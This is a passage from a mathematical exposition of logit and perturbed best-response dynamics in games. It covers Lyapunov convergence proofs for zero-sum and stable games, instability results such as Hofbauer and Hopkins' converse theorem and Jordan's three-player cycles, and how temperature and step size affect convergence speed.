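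Raising player 2's temperature in the zero-sum version to 5 × 0.66 = 3.3 also keeps the original Nash distribution. In general, a rescaled zero-sum game at a common temperature is equivalent to a zero-sum game with unequal temperatures. The earlier proof already allowed unequal temperatures, and the weighted V is the ordinary V of the equivalent zero-sum game.

### Games with two actions each

For two-by-two games the test involves no equations, only a sign. Let

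a = a₁₁ − a₁₂ − a₂₁ + a₂₂,

and define b from player 2's payoffs in the same way. The game is a rescaled zero-sum game if a and b have opposite signs.

The slopes a and b have opposite signs whenever the only Nash equilibrium is fully mixed. Here player 1's gain from choosing the first action instead of the second is linear in y₁ with slope a, and player 2's gain is linear in x₁ with slope b. Both gains are zero at the equilibrium. If both slopes were positive, there would be a second equilibrium in which both players choose the first action. If both were negative, there would be one in which player 1 chooses the first action and player 2 the second. If either slope were zero, that player would be indifferent whatever the opponent did, so any pure strategy of that player together with a best response to it would be an equilibrium.

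The converse is false, since a game with opposite signs can have a pure equilibrium when one player has a dominant action. The theorem applies to that game too.

### One population playing a symmetric game

In many models from biology and economics, a single population plays against itself. Let xᵢ be the share of members who use action i and F(x) the vector of payoffs to the actions. If members meet at random to play a game with matrix A, then F(x) = Ax, but F can also be nonlinear. The dynamic is ẋ = p − x, where p maximises p·F(x) + τv(p). Let V be the population's shortfall.

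The cross term is now ẋ·DF(x)ẋ, where DF is the matrix of partial derivatives of F, and the proof only requires that it is never positive. Hofbauer and Sandholm call a game stable if

ξ·DF(x)ξ ≤ 0

at every state x, for every ξ whose entries add up to zero. In words, when a few members switch actions, the payoffs of the actions they adopt improve by no more than the payoffs of the actions they abandon. In a stable game V̇ ≤ −V, as before.

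Traffic is the standard example. Suppose one road takes 10 + 20x₁ minutes and another takes 20 + 10x₂ minutes, where x₁ and x₂ are the shares of drivers on each road. Each driver who switches roads slows the new road and speeds up the old one, so the game is stable. In the Nash equilibrium, two thirds of drivers take the first road. With logit choice and a temperature of 5 minutes, the first road's share converges to 60% from every starting point.

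V may not be convex when F is nonlinear, so uniqueness needs a different argument. Suppose x and z were two rest points. At a rest point, all entries of F(x) + τ∇v(x) are equal, so this vector gives zero when multiplied by z − x. The same is true of F(z) + τ∇v(z). Subtracting gives

(z − x)·(F(z) − F(x)) + τ(z − x)·(∇v(z) − ∇v(x)) = 0.

The first term is zero or negative because the game is stable, and the second is negative because v is strictly concave. The equation therefore cannot hold. Hofbauer and Sandholm use essentially this argument for stable games with any number of populations.

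Several well-known classes of games are stable. In a symmetric zero-sum game, ξ·Aξ is always zero. It is negative in games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy, a concept that John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 for animal conflicts. A strategy x* is evolutionarily stable if it is a best response to itself and if, against any other best response y to x*, it earns more than y earns against itself. If x* uses every action, then every strategy y is a best response to it, so

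(x* − y)·Ax* = 0 and (x* − y)·Ay > 0.

Subtracting the second from the first gives (x* − y)·A(x* − y) < 0. Since x* is in the interior, every direction ξ is a multiple of x* − y for some y, so ξ·Aξ is negative in every direction.

Whether the proof holds for rock-paper-scissors depends on the payoffs and the temperature. If the payoff is w for a win and −l for a loss, then ξ·Aξ = −½(w − l) Σᵢ ξᵢ². This cross term makes V fall faster if w > l and vanishes if w = l. If w < l, it works against convergence, and the proof fails at low temperatures.

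Two-player games in the class have no such margin, because their cross terms always sum to zero. If the players move in directions ξ and η, this sum is ξ·Aη + ξ·Bη. Replacing ξ with −ξ reverses its sign, so a sum that is never positive must always be zero. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove the same for any number of populations whose members' payoffs do not depend on their own population. A small change in payoffs can therefore take a two-player game out of the class, while a population game with a strictly negative cross term stays stable under small enough changes.

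### Networks of two-player games

With three or more players, we can infer almost nothing from the zero-sum condition alone. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a third player with only one action, whose payoff is minus the others' total payoff. Ewerhart and Valkanova use this construction to turn a two-player game in which fictitious play does not converge into a three-player zero-sum game with the same behaviour.

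The proof extends to zero-sum networks, in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, uses the same mixed strategy in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. All players' payoffs must sum to zero, but the individual games need not be zero-sum. For example, player 2 may have an action that takes a dollar from player 1 and gives it to player 3. The earlier construction is not such a network, because its third player's payoff depends on the combination of two other players' actions.

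Write xᵢ for player i's whole mixed strategy and Aᵢⱼ for player i's payoff matrix in the game with player j. V is the sum of all the shortfalls, and the cross terms add up to

Σ ẋᵢ·Aᵢⱼẋⱼ,

where the sum runs over all players i and their neighbours j. They no longer cancel in pairs, but the total is still zero. Suppose every player's strategy shifts slightly, from xᵢ to xᵢ + tξᵢ. The network's total payoff is then a quadratic function of t. It is zero for every small t, so the coefficient of t² must be zero, and that coefficient is Σ ξᵢ·Aᵢⱼξⱼ. V is also strictly convex, since the current payoffs add up to zero and each player's payoff is linear in the neighbours' strategies taken together. In a general three-player game, a player's payoff involves products of the opponents' probabilities, and this second step fails too.

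*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) proves uniqueness directly for logit choice. If x and z are both Nash distributions, their logit equations imply that

τ Σ [KL(xᵢ‖zᵢ) + KL(zᵢ‖xᵢ)]

equals a sum of payoff differences, which is zero in such a network. All the divergences are then zero, so x = z. The unperturbed game is less well behaved. As *Near-Optimal Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov games* (2023) notes, a zero-sum network can have several Nash equilibria that give a player different payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same payoff.

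The network's Nash distribution is also an equilibrium of a zero-sum game with entropy in the payoffs. For two players, we obtained such a game by adding each player's own entropy to their payoff and subtracting their opponent's. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) splits the subtracted entropy equally among a player's neighbours. If player 1 has three neighbours, each neighbour's payoff falls by a third of player 1's entropy, so the payoffs still sum to zero. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) bounds the error after a finite number of rounds for players who learn from samples.

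Rescaling also works in networks if each player can be given a fixed positive weight so that the weighted payoffs add up to zero. The Lyapunov function is then the weighted sum of the shortfalls. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (2025) proves convergence to a unique logit equilibrium under this condition for a related model in which each node is a population of learners.

The weights must agree across the whole network, so it is not enough for each two-player game to be a rescaled zero-sum game on its own. Ewerhart and Valkanova show that consistent weights always exist for conflicts on a network without cycles, since one can start with any player, choose the neighbours' weights to match, and work outwards. On a cycle, the last weight may be inconsistent with the first. In their example, three players form a triangle, and each values winning at 6 against the next player and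 at 3 against the previous one. Each player's weight must then be twice the previous player's, so going round the triangle would require the first player's weight to be eight times itself. The game has a unique equilibrium, in which every player chooses low effort, but unperturbed fictitious play can cycle forever.

### Continuous action sets

Perkins and Leslie (2014), in *Stochastic fictitious play with continuous action sets*, study the logit dynamic in games where each player chooses a number, such as a price, quantity or position, from a bounded interval. They assume that payoffs are bounded and Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in an action changes the payoff by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

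A mixed strategy is now a probability distribution over the interval. Let r(s, y) be player 1's expected payoff from action s against player 2's distribution y. The logit response has the density

p(s) = exp(r(s, y)/τ) / ∫ exp(r(u, y)/τ) du,

where the integral runs over player 1's interval. This is the logit formula with an integral in place of the sum. It maximises expected payoff plus τ times the entropy −∫ p(s) log p(s) ds.

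Player 2 still loses what player 1 wins, so the cancellation still works, and Perkins and Leslie derive V̇ ≤ −V as in the finite case. But V may be infinite, because a distribution that puts positive probability on a single point has no density, and its entropy counts as minus infinity. With finitely many actions, a path that starts at a pure strategy leaves the boundary immediately. Here, such a path still has probability at least e⁻ᵗ on its starting point at every time t, so V stays infinite.

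Perkins and Leslie get around this by splitting the path into two parts:

x(t) = e⁻ᵗx(0) + (1 − e⁻ᵗ)σ(t).

Here σ(t) is a weighted average of the logit responses up to time t. Since payoffs are bounded and Lipschitz continuous, all logit densities lie between 1/D and D for some number D and have slopes of at most D. Such densities form a compact set, which means that every sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to a density in the set. On this set V is bounded, and states with small V are close to a rest point.

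We then compare the original path after time t with a second path that starts at σ(t), where σ is defined for both players. V falls exponentially along the second path, so that path gets as close as we like to a rest point after some time s. The two paths start within 2e⁻ᵗ of each other, and the distance between them grows by at most a factor of eᵏˢ during that time, where k is a constant. If we fix s first and then choose t large enough, the original path also ends up close to the rest point. Perkins and Leslie state their theorem as convergence to the set of logit equilibria, but V is strictly convex among densities, so the set contains only one equilibrium.

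Compactness depends on how one measures distance. For the differential equation, Perkins and Leslie use total variation, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to every possible set of actions. By this measure, always choosing 0.5 is as far as possible from always choosing 0.501, and the set of all distributions is not compact. The restriction to bounded, smooth densities is therefore necessary. A weaker measure treats these two distributions as close and makes the whole set compact. This is useful for analyzing players who learn from actual play, because their records consist of individual points.

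One of their examples is a continuous version of matching pennies in which player 1 chooses s and player 2 chooses u, both between 0 and 1, and player 1 wins (s − ½)(u − ½). Expected payoffs depend only on the players' average choices, so any pair of distributions with averages of ½ is a Nash equilibrium. At every temperature, the only logit equilibrium is the uniform distribution for both players. The logit response can still be very sensitive to the opponent's average choice. At τ = 0.005, the temperature in their simulation, an opponent's average of 0.51 makes the density at 1 about 7.4 times as high as at 0.

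Other work relaxes the assumptions about entropy and linear payoffs. *Generalized Perturbed Best Response Dynamics with a Continuum of Strategies* (Lahkar, Mukherjee and Roy, 2021) extends convergence in single-population stable games to other perturbation functions, including the continuous counterpart of the logarithmic function. *Entropic mean-field min-max problems via Best Response flow* (Lascu, 2023) covers payoff functions that are convex in one player's distribution and concave in the other's. *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2025) proves exponential convergence at a fixed temperature for games with two or more players, but it uses a gradient dynamic instead of a best-response one.

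### Potential games

Convergence in games of common interest has a different cause. If both players receive x·Ay, Hofbauer and Hopkins show that the function

U(x, y) = x·Ay + τv(x) + τv(y)

rises along every path except at rest points, because a move that improves one player's perturbed payoff also raises U. The same is true, after adjusting for scale, of games that pass the tangent-vector test with a positive c, and Hofbauer and Sandholm extend it to potential games, in which a single function captures all players' incentives. But U can have several peaks, so the rest point that a path reaches may depend on where it starts. Consider a hawk-dove game in which two hawks get −1 each, two doves get 1 each, and a hawk gets 2 against a dove, who gets 0. When one population plays this game against itself, it is a stable game, and half the members play hawk at the only rest point, whatever the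 temperature. When two separate populations play it against each other, the interaction numbers a and b are both −2, so c is positive. At τ = 0.25 there are then three logit rest points. Both populations play hawk half the time at one of them, while at the other two, one population plays hawk 98% of the time and the other 2%.

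## Why does convergence fail in other games?

In the two-population hawk-dove game at τ = 0.25, there is a rest point where both populations play hawk half the time. Almost all paths that start near this point move away from it. We can see when this happens in general by replacing the dynamic near a rest point with a linear approximation.

### The dynamic near a rest point

Let (x̂, ŷ) be a Nash distribution, and write a nearby state as x = x̂ + ξ and y = ŷ + η. Player 2's shift η changes the payoffs of player 1's actions by Aη, and player 1's target then changes by (1/τ)Q₁Aη. Here Q₁ is again the inverse of −v″, taken at x̂. Player 1's shift ξ likewise changes the payoffs of player 2's actions by Bᵀξ, where Bᵀ is B with rows and columns exchanged. To first order,

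ξ̇ = (1/τ)Q₁Aη − ξ,  η̇ = (1/τ)Q₂Bᵀξ − η.

In matrix form, the right-hand side is the Jacobian

J = (1/τ)QH − I

applied to (ξ, η). Q has the blocks Q₁ and Q₂ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. H has A and Bᵀ off the diagonal and zeros on it. (In this section H is a matrix, not entropy.) H contains the incentives of the game, and Q contains the players' responses to them. The identity matrix I comes from the terms −ξ and −η.

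If every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part, nearby paths converge to the rest point. If any has a positive real part, the rest point is unstable. Each eigenvalue μ of QH gives the eigenvalue μ/τ − 1 of J, so at a high enough temperature τ, every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part.

At low temperatures the sign of μ's real part decides. A player's expected payoff from an action does not depend on that player's own mixture, so the diagonal blocks of H are zero. QH therefore has zero trace, which means that its eigenvalues add up to zero. If any of them has a nonzero real part, another must have a positive real part c, and J then has an eigenvalue with real part c/τ − 1. This is positive for every τ below c. The rest point can therefore stay stable at arbitrarily low temperatures only if all eigenvalues of QH are purely imaginary. (Q changes slightly with τ because the Nash distribution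 moves, but near an interior equilibrium it approaches a fixed limit.)

Zero-sum games meet this condition for every Q. When B = −A, H is antisymmetric. Q^(1/2)HQ^(1/2) is then also antisymmetric, and it has the same eigenvalues as QH. The eigenvalues of a real antisymmetric matrix are imaginary, so those of J all have real part −1. In a rescaled zero-sum game, Q₂ absorbs the extra constant. For the worked example [[2, −1], [−1, 1]] at τ = 1, the eigenvalues are −1 ± 1.22i, so paths spiral into the Nash distribution.

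In a two-by-two game, μ² is a positive constant times the product of the interaction numbers a and b, so μ is imaginary if a and b have opposite signs, and one value of μ is positive if they have the same sign. In the hawk-dove game under logit choice, μ = ±0.5, so the half-and-half rest point is unstable for all τ below 0.5. Hofbauer and Hopkins prove that in common-interest games of any size, an isolated interior equilibrium is likewise unstable at low temperatures under every admissible perturbation.

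### The converse theorem

Theorem 4.3 of Hofbauer and Hopkins is a converse to their convergence theorem. Suppose a two-player game has an isolated equilibrium in which both players use every action. If, for every pair of admissible perturbation functions, the nearby Nash distribution is stable at arbitrarily small temperatures, then the game is a rescaled zero-sum game.

The proof looks for shifts ξ and η, each with entries that add up to zero, such that

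ξ·Aη > 0 and ξ·Bη > 0.

In words, player 2's shift makes player 1's shift profitable, and player 1's makes player 2's profitable. Given such a pair, we can choose Q so that the two shifts reinforce each other. Let u be Aη with its average subtracted from each entry. Since ξ·u > 0, the matrix

Q₁ = ξξᵀ/(ξ·u) + P − uuᵀ/(u·u)

is symmetric and positive definite on vectors whose entries add up to zero, where P subtracts the average from a vector. It also sends Aη exactly to ξ. Constructing Q₂ in the same way sends Bᵀξ to η. Then QH leaves (ξ, η) unchanged, so it has the eigenvalue 1, and J has the eigenvalue 1/τ − 1, which is positive for τ below 1.

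In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) construct perturbation functions with these second derivatives by adding a quadratic function to a small multiple of entropy. They can also choose the functions so that their gradients vanish at the equilibrium, which makes the equilibrium itself a Nash distribution at every temperature.

Now suppose no such pair of shifts exists. For a fixed η, ξ·Aη and ξ·Bη are linear functions of ξ that are never both positive. Neither is zero for all ξ, because the equilibrium is isolated. Two nonzero linear functions are both positive somewhere unless one is a negative multiple of the other, so ξ·Bη = cξ·Aη for some c < 0. Comparing η, η′ and η + η′ shows that c is the same for every η, so the game meets the test for a rescaled zero-sum game.

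The theorem covers only low temperatures and does not rule out convergence to pure equilibria, which are typically stable because Q shrinks to zero near them. Equilibria that use only some of the actions are harder to analyse, since Q/τ could grow without bound in the entries for unused actions. Hofbauer and Hopkins rule this out only for logit choice, where those entries of Q shrink exponentially as τ falls. So and Ma cover a wider class of functions, which mainly requires that the probability of an inferior action fall faster than τ. Entropy meets this requirement, but the logarithmic function does not.

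A game fails the theorem's test if just one perturbation destabilises an equilibrium, even though the same equilibrium may be stable under logit choice and many other rules.

### Stable for some perturbations or stable for all

With three or more actions, the stability of a mixed equilibrium can depend on the perturbation. Ellison and Fudenberg (2000), in *Learning purified mixed equilibria*, study 3×3 games played by two large populations and conclude that learning can sometimes justify even complicated mixed equilibria. Hofbauer and Hopkins report that Ellison and Fudenberg's simulations with randomly drawn games suggest that a significant proportion of games with mixed equilibria have one that is stable under some perturbation.

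About one random 3×3 game in seven has a mixed equilibrium that is stable under logit choice at every temperature, if all payoffs are drawn independently from a normal distribution and a constant is then added to the payoffs of each action so that the uniform mixture is an equilibrium. The probability of drawing a rescaled zero-sum game this way is zero. Under logit choice, the values of μ² are, up to a positive factor, the eigenvalues of a product of two random 2×2 matrices. Both eigenvalues are real with probability π/4, and they have opposite signs with probability 1/2. Both are therefore negative, which makes every μ imaginary, with probability (π/4 − 1/2)/2, or about 0.14.

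Symmetric games are much less favourable to convergence if both players have the same perturbation function. Whenever μ is an eigenvalue of Q₁A, both μ and −μ are eigenvalues of QH, so one of them has a positive real part unless μ is imaginary. In rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of w for a win, −l for a loss and 0 for a draw, the uniform mixture is unstable under logit choice with two separate populations when τ is below |w − l|/6. But with a single population and w > l, every path converges to it. The instability arises because the two populations drift in opposite directions, which a single population cannot do. With w = 1 and l = 0, the game is a relabelled version of the one Lloyd Shapley used in 1964 to show that fictitious play can cycle forever.

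Hofbauer and Hopkins acknowledge that whether "stable for some" or "stable for all" matters more is partly a matter of taste. They favour the stricter criterion, "stable for all", because nobody knows exactly how people learn, let alone what form the payoff perturbations take. The weaker criterion can also be too permissive. They cite a 2003 result by William Sandholm that, if the set of allowed perturbations is broad enough, any mixed equilibrium can be stable under one of them. But an equilibrium can fail the stricter criterion because of a single implausible perturbation.

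### Do random shocks give the same answer?

The proof of the converse uses the freedom to choose any positive definite Q₁ and Q₂. With random payoff shocks, raising one action's payoff must make every other action less likely, so the off-diagonal entries of Q₁ and Q₂ must be negative. Hofbauer and Hopkins conjectured that the converse still holds under this restriction, and they knew of no counterexample.

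The conjecture is false for games with three actions per player. One counterexample is

A = [[5, 0, 0], [2, 1, 2], [0, 0, 5]],  B = [[−7, −3, 0], [0, −1, 0], [0, −3, −7]].

The only interior equilibrium is the uniform mixture for both players. To describe the interactions, compute aᵢⱼ − aᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − aᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + aᵢ₊₁,ⱼ₊₁ for neighbouring rows and columns, and do the same for B. This gives

Â = [[4, 1], [1, 4]],  B̂ = −[[5, 2], [2, 5]].

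These matrices are not proportional, so the game is not a rescaled zero-sum game.

Now let the perturbations come from any random shocks with positive density. Let tᵢⱼ be minus the entry of Q₁ in row i and column j, which is positive. Measured in steps between neighbouring actions, Q₁ becomes

T₁ = [[t₁₂ + t₁₃, t₁₃], [t₁₃, t₂₃ + t₁₃]].

T₁ has positive entries and a positive determinant, and so does T₂, the corresponding matrix for player 2. The values of μ² are the eigenvalues of T₁ÂT₂B̂ᵀ, which is minus a product of four matrices with positive entries and positive determinants. That product therefore also has positive entries and a positive determinant. A 2×2 matrix with positive entries has two different real eigenvalues, and if its determinant is positive, both are positive. Both values of μ² are therefore negative, every μ is imaginary, and the Nash distribution is locally stable under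 all random shocks and at every temperature.

The argument uses only the signs of the entries and determinants, so small changes in the payoffs do not affect it. It does not extend directly to four or more actions, because larger matrices with positive entries can have complex eigenvalues. It also proves only local stability.

Theorem 4.3 still applies, so some deterministic perturbation must destabilise the equilibrium. Let player 1 shift probability from action 2 to action 1, so that ξ = (1, −1, 0), and let player 2 shift it from action 2 to actions 1 and 3, so that η = (1, −4, 3). Then ξ·Aη and ξ·Bη are both 1. Suppose the players find it very costly to move in any other direction, as they do with

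v₁(p) = entropy − K(p₃ − ⅓)²,  v₂(q) = entropy − K(7q₁ − 2q₂ − 5q₃)²

for a large K. Each player can then move easily only along a line, and on these two lines the players have a common interest. The uniform mixture is therefore unstable at low temperatures.

Under this perturbation, player 1 responds oddly to player 2's shift. The shift raises the payoffs of actions 1, 2 and 3 by 5, 4 and 15 times its size, yet player 1 moves probability from action 2 to action 1 and leaves action 3 almost unchanged. The costs must also be extreme. If they are equally steep for both players, they must make the curvature of −v in the other directions more than 80 times that of entropy alone. In this game, "stable for all" fails only because the class of perturbations includes ones like this.

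### Cycles with three players

With three players, the dynamics can be unstable under ordinary logit choice even in a game of matching pennies. In James Jordan's 1993 version, player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. Each player wins 1 for succeeding and loses 1 for failing. In the only equilibrium, everyone shows heads half the time, and this is also the only Nash distribution.

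Benaïm and Hirsch (1999), in *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games*, analyse the perturbed dynamic for this game. Under logit choice, a small rise in the next player's probability of heads raises the target of player 1 or 2 by 1/τ times as much. For player 3, a rise in player 1's probability lowers the target by the same multiple. Going once round the circle therefore multiplies a deviation by −1/τ³, so the eigenvalues of QH/τ are the three cube roots of −1/τ³:

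−1/τ and (1/τ)(½ ± 0.866i).

In two-player matching pennies, the corresponding square roots of −1/τ² are purely imaginary. Cube roots of a negative number cannot all be imaginary, so two of them have positive real parts. After subtracting 1, the real part is 1/(2τ) − 1, and the Nash distribution is unstable for τ below ½. (The paper prints a stricter condition for three players, but its own eigenvalue formula gives this one.)

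To show that the paths cycle, Benaïm and Hirsch relabel player 2's actions so that an increase in any player's probability pushes down the probability of the player who responds to it. An earlier theorem of Hirsch's then implies that all long-run behaviour lies on a two-dimensional surface inside the cube of states. The Poincaré–Bendixson theorem implies that a path on such a surface must approach a closed loop if it does not approach a rest point. Since the Nash distribution repels paths on the surface, almost every path ends up cycling.

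They also prove that paths converge if the density of the difference between a player's two payoff shocks stays below ½ over the range of possible payoff differences. For logit choice, this density peaks at 1/(4τ), so the condition holds when τ is above ½. The two results therefore cover every temperature except ½. Just below ½, a cycle lasts about 3.6 units of time. If the state is a record of past play, the number of rounds played grows about 38-fold during each cycle.

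Making the payoffs add up to zero does not prevent these cycles. Let sᵢ be 1 if player i shows heads and −1 if player i shows tails, so that the three players' payoffs are s₁s₂, s₂s₃ and −s₃s₁. Suppose we subtract s₂s₃ from player 1's payoff, add s₃s₁ to player 2's and subtract s₁s₂ from player 3's. The payoffs now add up to zero in every outcome. Each change depends only on the opponents' actions, so no player's incentives change and the dynamic stays the same.

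In a two-player game, a term that depends only on the opponent's action involves just one player, so it cannot offset an interaction between the two. With three players, such a term can contain an interaction between the two opponents. The total may then be zero even though the interactions that drive behaviour do not cancel. In the Lyapunov calculation for Jordan's game, the cross terms add up to

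4(ẋ₁ẋ₂ + ẋ₂ẋ₃ − ẋ₃ẋ₁),

where xᵢ is player i's probability of heads. This is positive when all three probabilities rise at the same speed, and no choice of positive weights for the players makes it vanish. The game is also not a zero-sum network: in the version whose payoffs add up to zero, a player's payoff depends on how the other two interact.

### Uniform stability with any number of players

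So and Ma ask which mixed equilibria are stable for all perturbations in games with any number of players. For an interior equilibrium, H now has a block for each pair of players, which describes how one player's payoffs respond to the other's strategy, and the diagonal blocks are again zero. So and Ma call an equilibrium pointwise uniformly stable if the eigenvalues of QH at the equilibrium are purely imaginary for every Q with positive definite blocks, and locally uniformly stable if the same is true at every state in some neighbourhood of it.

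Pointwise uniform stability is necessary for convergence under every choice of perturbation functions. If an interior equilibrium lacks it, then for some perturbation functions, any Nash distributions that approach the equilibrium become unstable once the temperature τ is small enough. Local uniform stability of a game's only equilibrium is sufficient for nearby paths to converge to the Nash distribution at low temperatures under every choice of perturbation functions, provided that players move in small enough discrete steps. The sufficient condition covers a neighbourhood of the equilibrium because the Nash distribution usually lies near the equilibrium rather than exactly on it.

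An equilibrium of a three-player game can be pointwise uniformly stable without being locally uniformly stable. Suppose everyone wins 1 if the number of tails is even and loses 1 if it is odd. When all players mix evenly, each is indifferent, and remains so if only one of the others changes strategy. H is therefore zero at this equilibrium, so the equilibrium is pointwise uniformly stable. Under logit choice, J = −I, so it is stable at every temperature. But if all players lean towards heads, each gains by leaning further, so the equilibrium is not locally uniformly stable. If the players' perturbation functions slightly favour tails, the nearby Nash distributions lie at a distance proportional to √τ from the equilibrium and are unstable at low temperatures.

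In a two-player game this difference disappears, because H contains only the payoff matrices and is the same at every state. Hofbauer and Hopkins's theorem then implies that the uniformly stable isolated interior equilibria are exactly those of rescaled zero-sum games. With more players, such equilibria of zero-sum networks are also uniformly stable, because the networks' cross terms always cancel and H is antisymmetric.

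So and Ma believe their necessary condition can be strengthened, so that almost all perturbations destabilise any equilibrium that is not uniformly stable. The counterexample to the random-shock conjecture rules this out for two players. Its equilibrium is not uniformly stable, but it is stable for every pair Q₁, Q₂ with negative off-diagonal entries. These pairs make up a substantial share of all possible pairs.

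### The link to Pareto optimality

A joint strategy is weakly Pareto optimal if no other joint strategy makes every player strictly better off. So and Ma apply this idea after removing the part of each player's payoff that does not depend on that player's own strategy. If fᵢ is player i's payoff and x* the equilibrium, what remains is

f̃ᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ),

where x₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies. This is player i's gain from choosing xᵢ instead of the equilibrium strategy while the others play x₋ᵢ. Their Theorem 1 states that if an interior equilibrium is locally uniformly stable, no joint strategy near it makes all these gains positive.

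For two players, the gains are ξ·Aη and ξ·Bη, where ξ and η are the shifts away from equilibrium. A joint deviation that benefits both players is exactly the pair of shifts that Hofbauer and Hopkins use to construct an unstable dynamic. So for isolated interior equilibria of two-player games, uniform stability, this form of Pareto optimality and being a rescaled zero-sum game are all equivalent. In 1978, Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial studied the two-player games whose fully mixed equilibria cannot be improved upon, but they did not study the dynamics.

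The proof for more players starts from a proposed joint deviation and lets each player move only along the line from their equilibrium strategy to the proposed one. The restricted game has one dimension per player and inherits uniform stability. Its Jacobian has only imaginary eigenvalues, even after the rows and columns of any group of players are deleted. Nonzero imaginary eigenvalues come in pairs iλ and −iλ, whose product λ² is positive, so all the resulting determinants are nonnegative, both for the Jacobian and for its negative. By a 1973 theorem of Jorge Moré and Werner Rheinboldt, at least one player then does not gain from the deviation.

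With three players, the implication holds in only one direction. In Jordan's game the three gains are s₁s₂, s₂s₃ and −s₃s₁, where sᵢ is now player i's average action. Their product is −(s₁s₂s₃)², so they can never all be positive. The equilibrium is therefore Pareto optimal in this sense even though it is unstable under logit choice at low temperatures. So and Ma also assert the converse in their introduction, that an equilibrium without uniform stability cannot be Pareto optimal in this sense, but Jordan's game is a counterexample.

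Removing part of the payoffs also limits what the result implies about the players' welfare. Suppose each player in matching pennies gets a bonus of 10 whenever the opponent shows heads. The bonus doesn't change either player's incentives, so the even mixture remains stable under every perturbation that peaks there, and each player earns 5 on average. If both always showed heads, player 1 would earn 11 and player 2 would earn 9.

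## How fast is convergence, and what happens as the temperature falls?

In zero-sum games, V(t) ≤ e⁻ᵗV(0) at every temperature. This bounds the players' shortfalls in perturbed payoff, but it does not directly bound how close they are to a Nash equilibrium in ordinary payoffs or how quickly their strategies converge.

For ordinary payoffs, the relevant quantity is the duality gap W, the total that the players could gain from exact best responses. Under logit choice, the smoothed maxima G₁ and G₂ are at least as large as the exact ones, so W ≤ G₁ + G₂. This sum equals V plus τ times the entropies of x and y. Therefore

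W(t) ≤ e⁻ᵗV(0) + τ(log n + log m).

The first term depends on the starting point and decays with time. The second comes from the smoothing and falls only if τ does. If both players in the worked example, A = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]], start by always choosing their first action and τ = 0.1, then V(0) is 3.0 and the bound is 3e⁻ᵗ + 0.139. After about 3 units of time the second term is larger, and from then on lowering the temperature would improve the guarantee more than waiting longer.

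To guarantee a gap of at most ε, we can limit each term to ε/2, which means setting τ = ε/(2(log n + log m)). If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, V(0) is at most 2 + ε/2, and the required time is log(4/ε + 1). For ε = 0.01, that is 6.0 units of time, however many actions the players have.

For the strategies themselves, the earlier lower bound on V gives

KL(x(t)‖x̂) + KL(y(t)‖ŷ) ≤ e⁻ᵗV(0)/τ,

where (x̂, ŷ) is the Nash distribution. Dividing by τ weakens the guarantee at low temperatures, but only by a delay of log(1/τ). With two actions, the divergence is at least twice the squared difference in probability. From the same start in the worked example, both probabilities are therefore within 0.01 of the Nash distribution by time 11.9 at τ = 0.1, and by time 14.2 at τ = 0.01.

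This bound is loose in the later stages. It guarantees only that the distance shrinks like e^(−t/2), but close to the rest point V falls at a rate of nearly 2V, so the distance shrinks like e^(−t).

### Rotation at low temperatures

So far a low temperature looks almost free. Its cost appears in the shape of the path near the rest point. In the worked example, a player's payoff difference changes by 5 for each unit of change in the opponent's probability, and a logit probability p responds to a payoff difference with slope p(1 − p)/τ. The earlier linear approximation therefore has the eigenvalues −1 ± iω, with

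ω = (5/τ)√(x̂₁(1 − x̂₁)ŷ₁(1 − ŷ₁)).

At τ = 1 this gives ω = 1.22, and at τ = 0.1 it gives 12.0. At lower temperatures ω is close to 1.2/τ.

The real part, −1, sets the rate at which play approaches the rest point, and it does not depend on the temperature. The imaginary part sets the speed of rotation. At τ = 1, one full turn around the rest point takes 5.2 units of time, during which the distance to it shrinks by a factor of about 170, so the path hardly looks like a spiral. At τ = 0.1, a turn takes 0.52 units and the distance shrinks by 41%. At τ = 0.01, a turn takes 0.052 units and the distance shrinks by 5%. At low temperatures, the players react so sharply to small payoff differences that play circles the rest point many times before it settles.

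This applies to equilibria in which players mix. If the only equilibrium is pure and each player's action is strictly better than the alternatives, p approaches 0 or 1 exponentially fast as τ falls, so the slope p(1 − p)/τ goes to zero and the rotation disappears.

### Updates in discrete steps

Rotation does no harm in continuous time, but players and algorithms usually adjust in steps. Suppose that in each update, both players move a fraction η of the way to their current targets:

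x ← x + η(p(y) − x),  y ← y + η(q(x) − y).

They update simultaneously, so both targets use the old strategies. Near the rest point, each update multiplies deviations by 1 − η ± iηω. The squared size of this number is

(1 − η)² + η²ω² = 1 − 2η + η²(1 + ω²),

which is below 1 only if

η < 2/(1 + ω²).

Each step follows the tangent of a curved path, so it ends slightly too far out. This overshoot grows with the square of ηω, whereas the inward pull grows only with η. The distance shrinks fastest when η is half the limit. In the worked example, the values are:

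| τ | ω | Largest stable step | Best step | Updates to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 12.0 | 0.014 | 0.0069 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 120 | 0.00014 | 0.00007 | 20,000 |

Lowering the temperature by a factor of ten thus requires about a hundred times as many updates. A step size above the limit makes the rest point unstable, even though the differential equation converges to it. With τ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, for example, a small deviation grows by about 12% per update.

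If x and y are records of past play, the step in round r is about 1/r, so it eventually falls below the limit, however small. This takes about 70 rounds at τ = 0.1 and about 7,200 at τ = 0.01. Until then, the records can move away from the Nash distribution even when they start close to it.

So and Ma prove a general version of this condition for equilibria that are stable under every perturbation, which include the isolated interior equilibria of zero-sum games. Their step-size condition, in the notation used here, is

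η ≤ ½ · 1/(1 + ω²),

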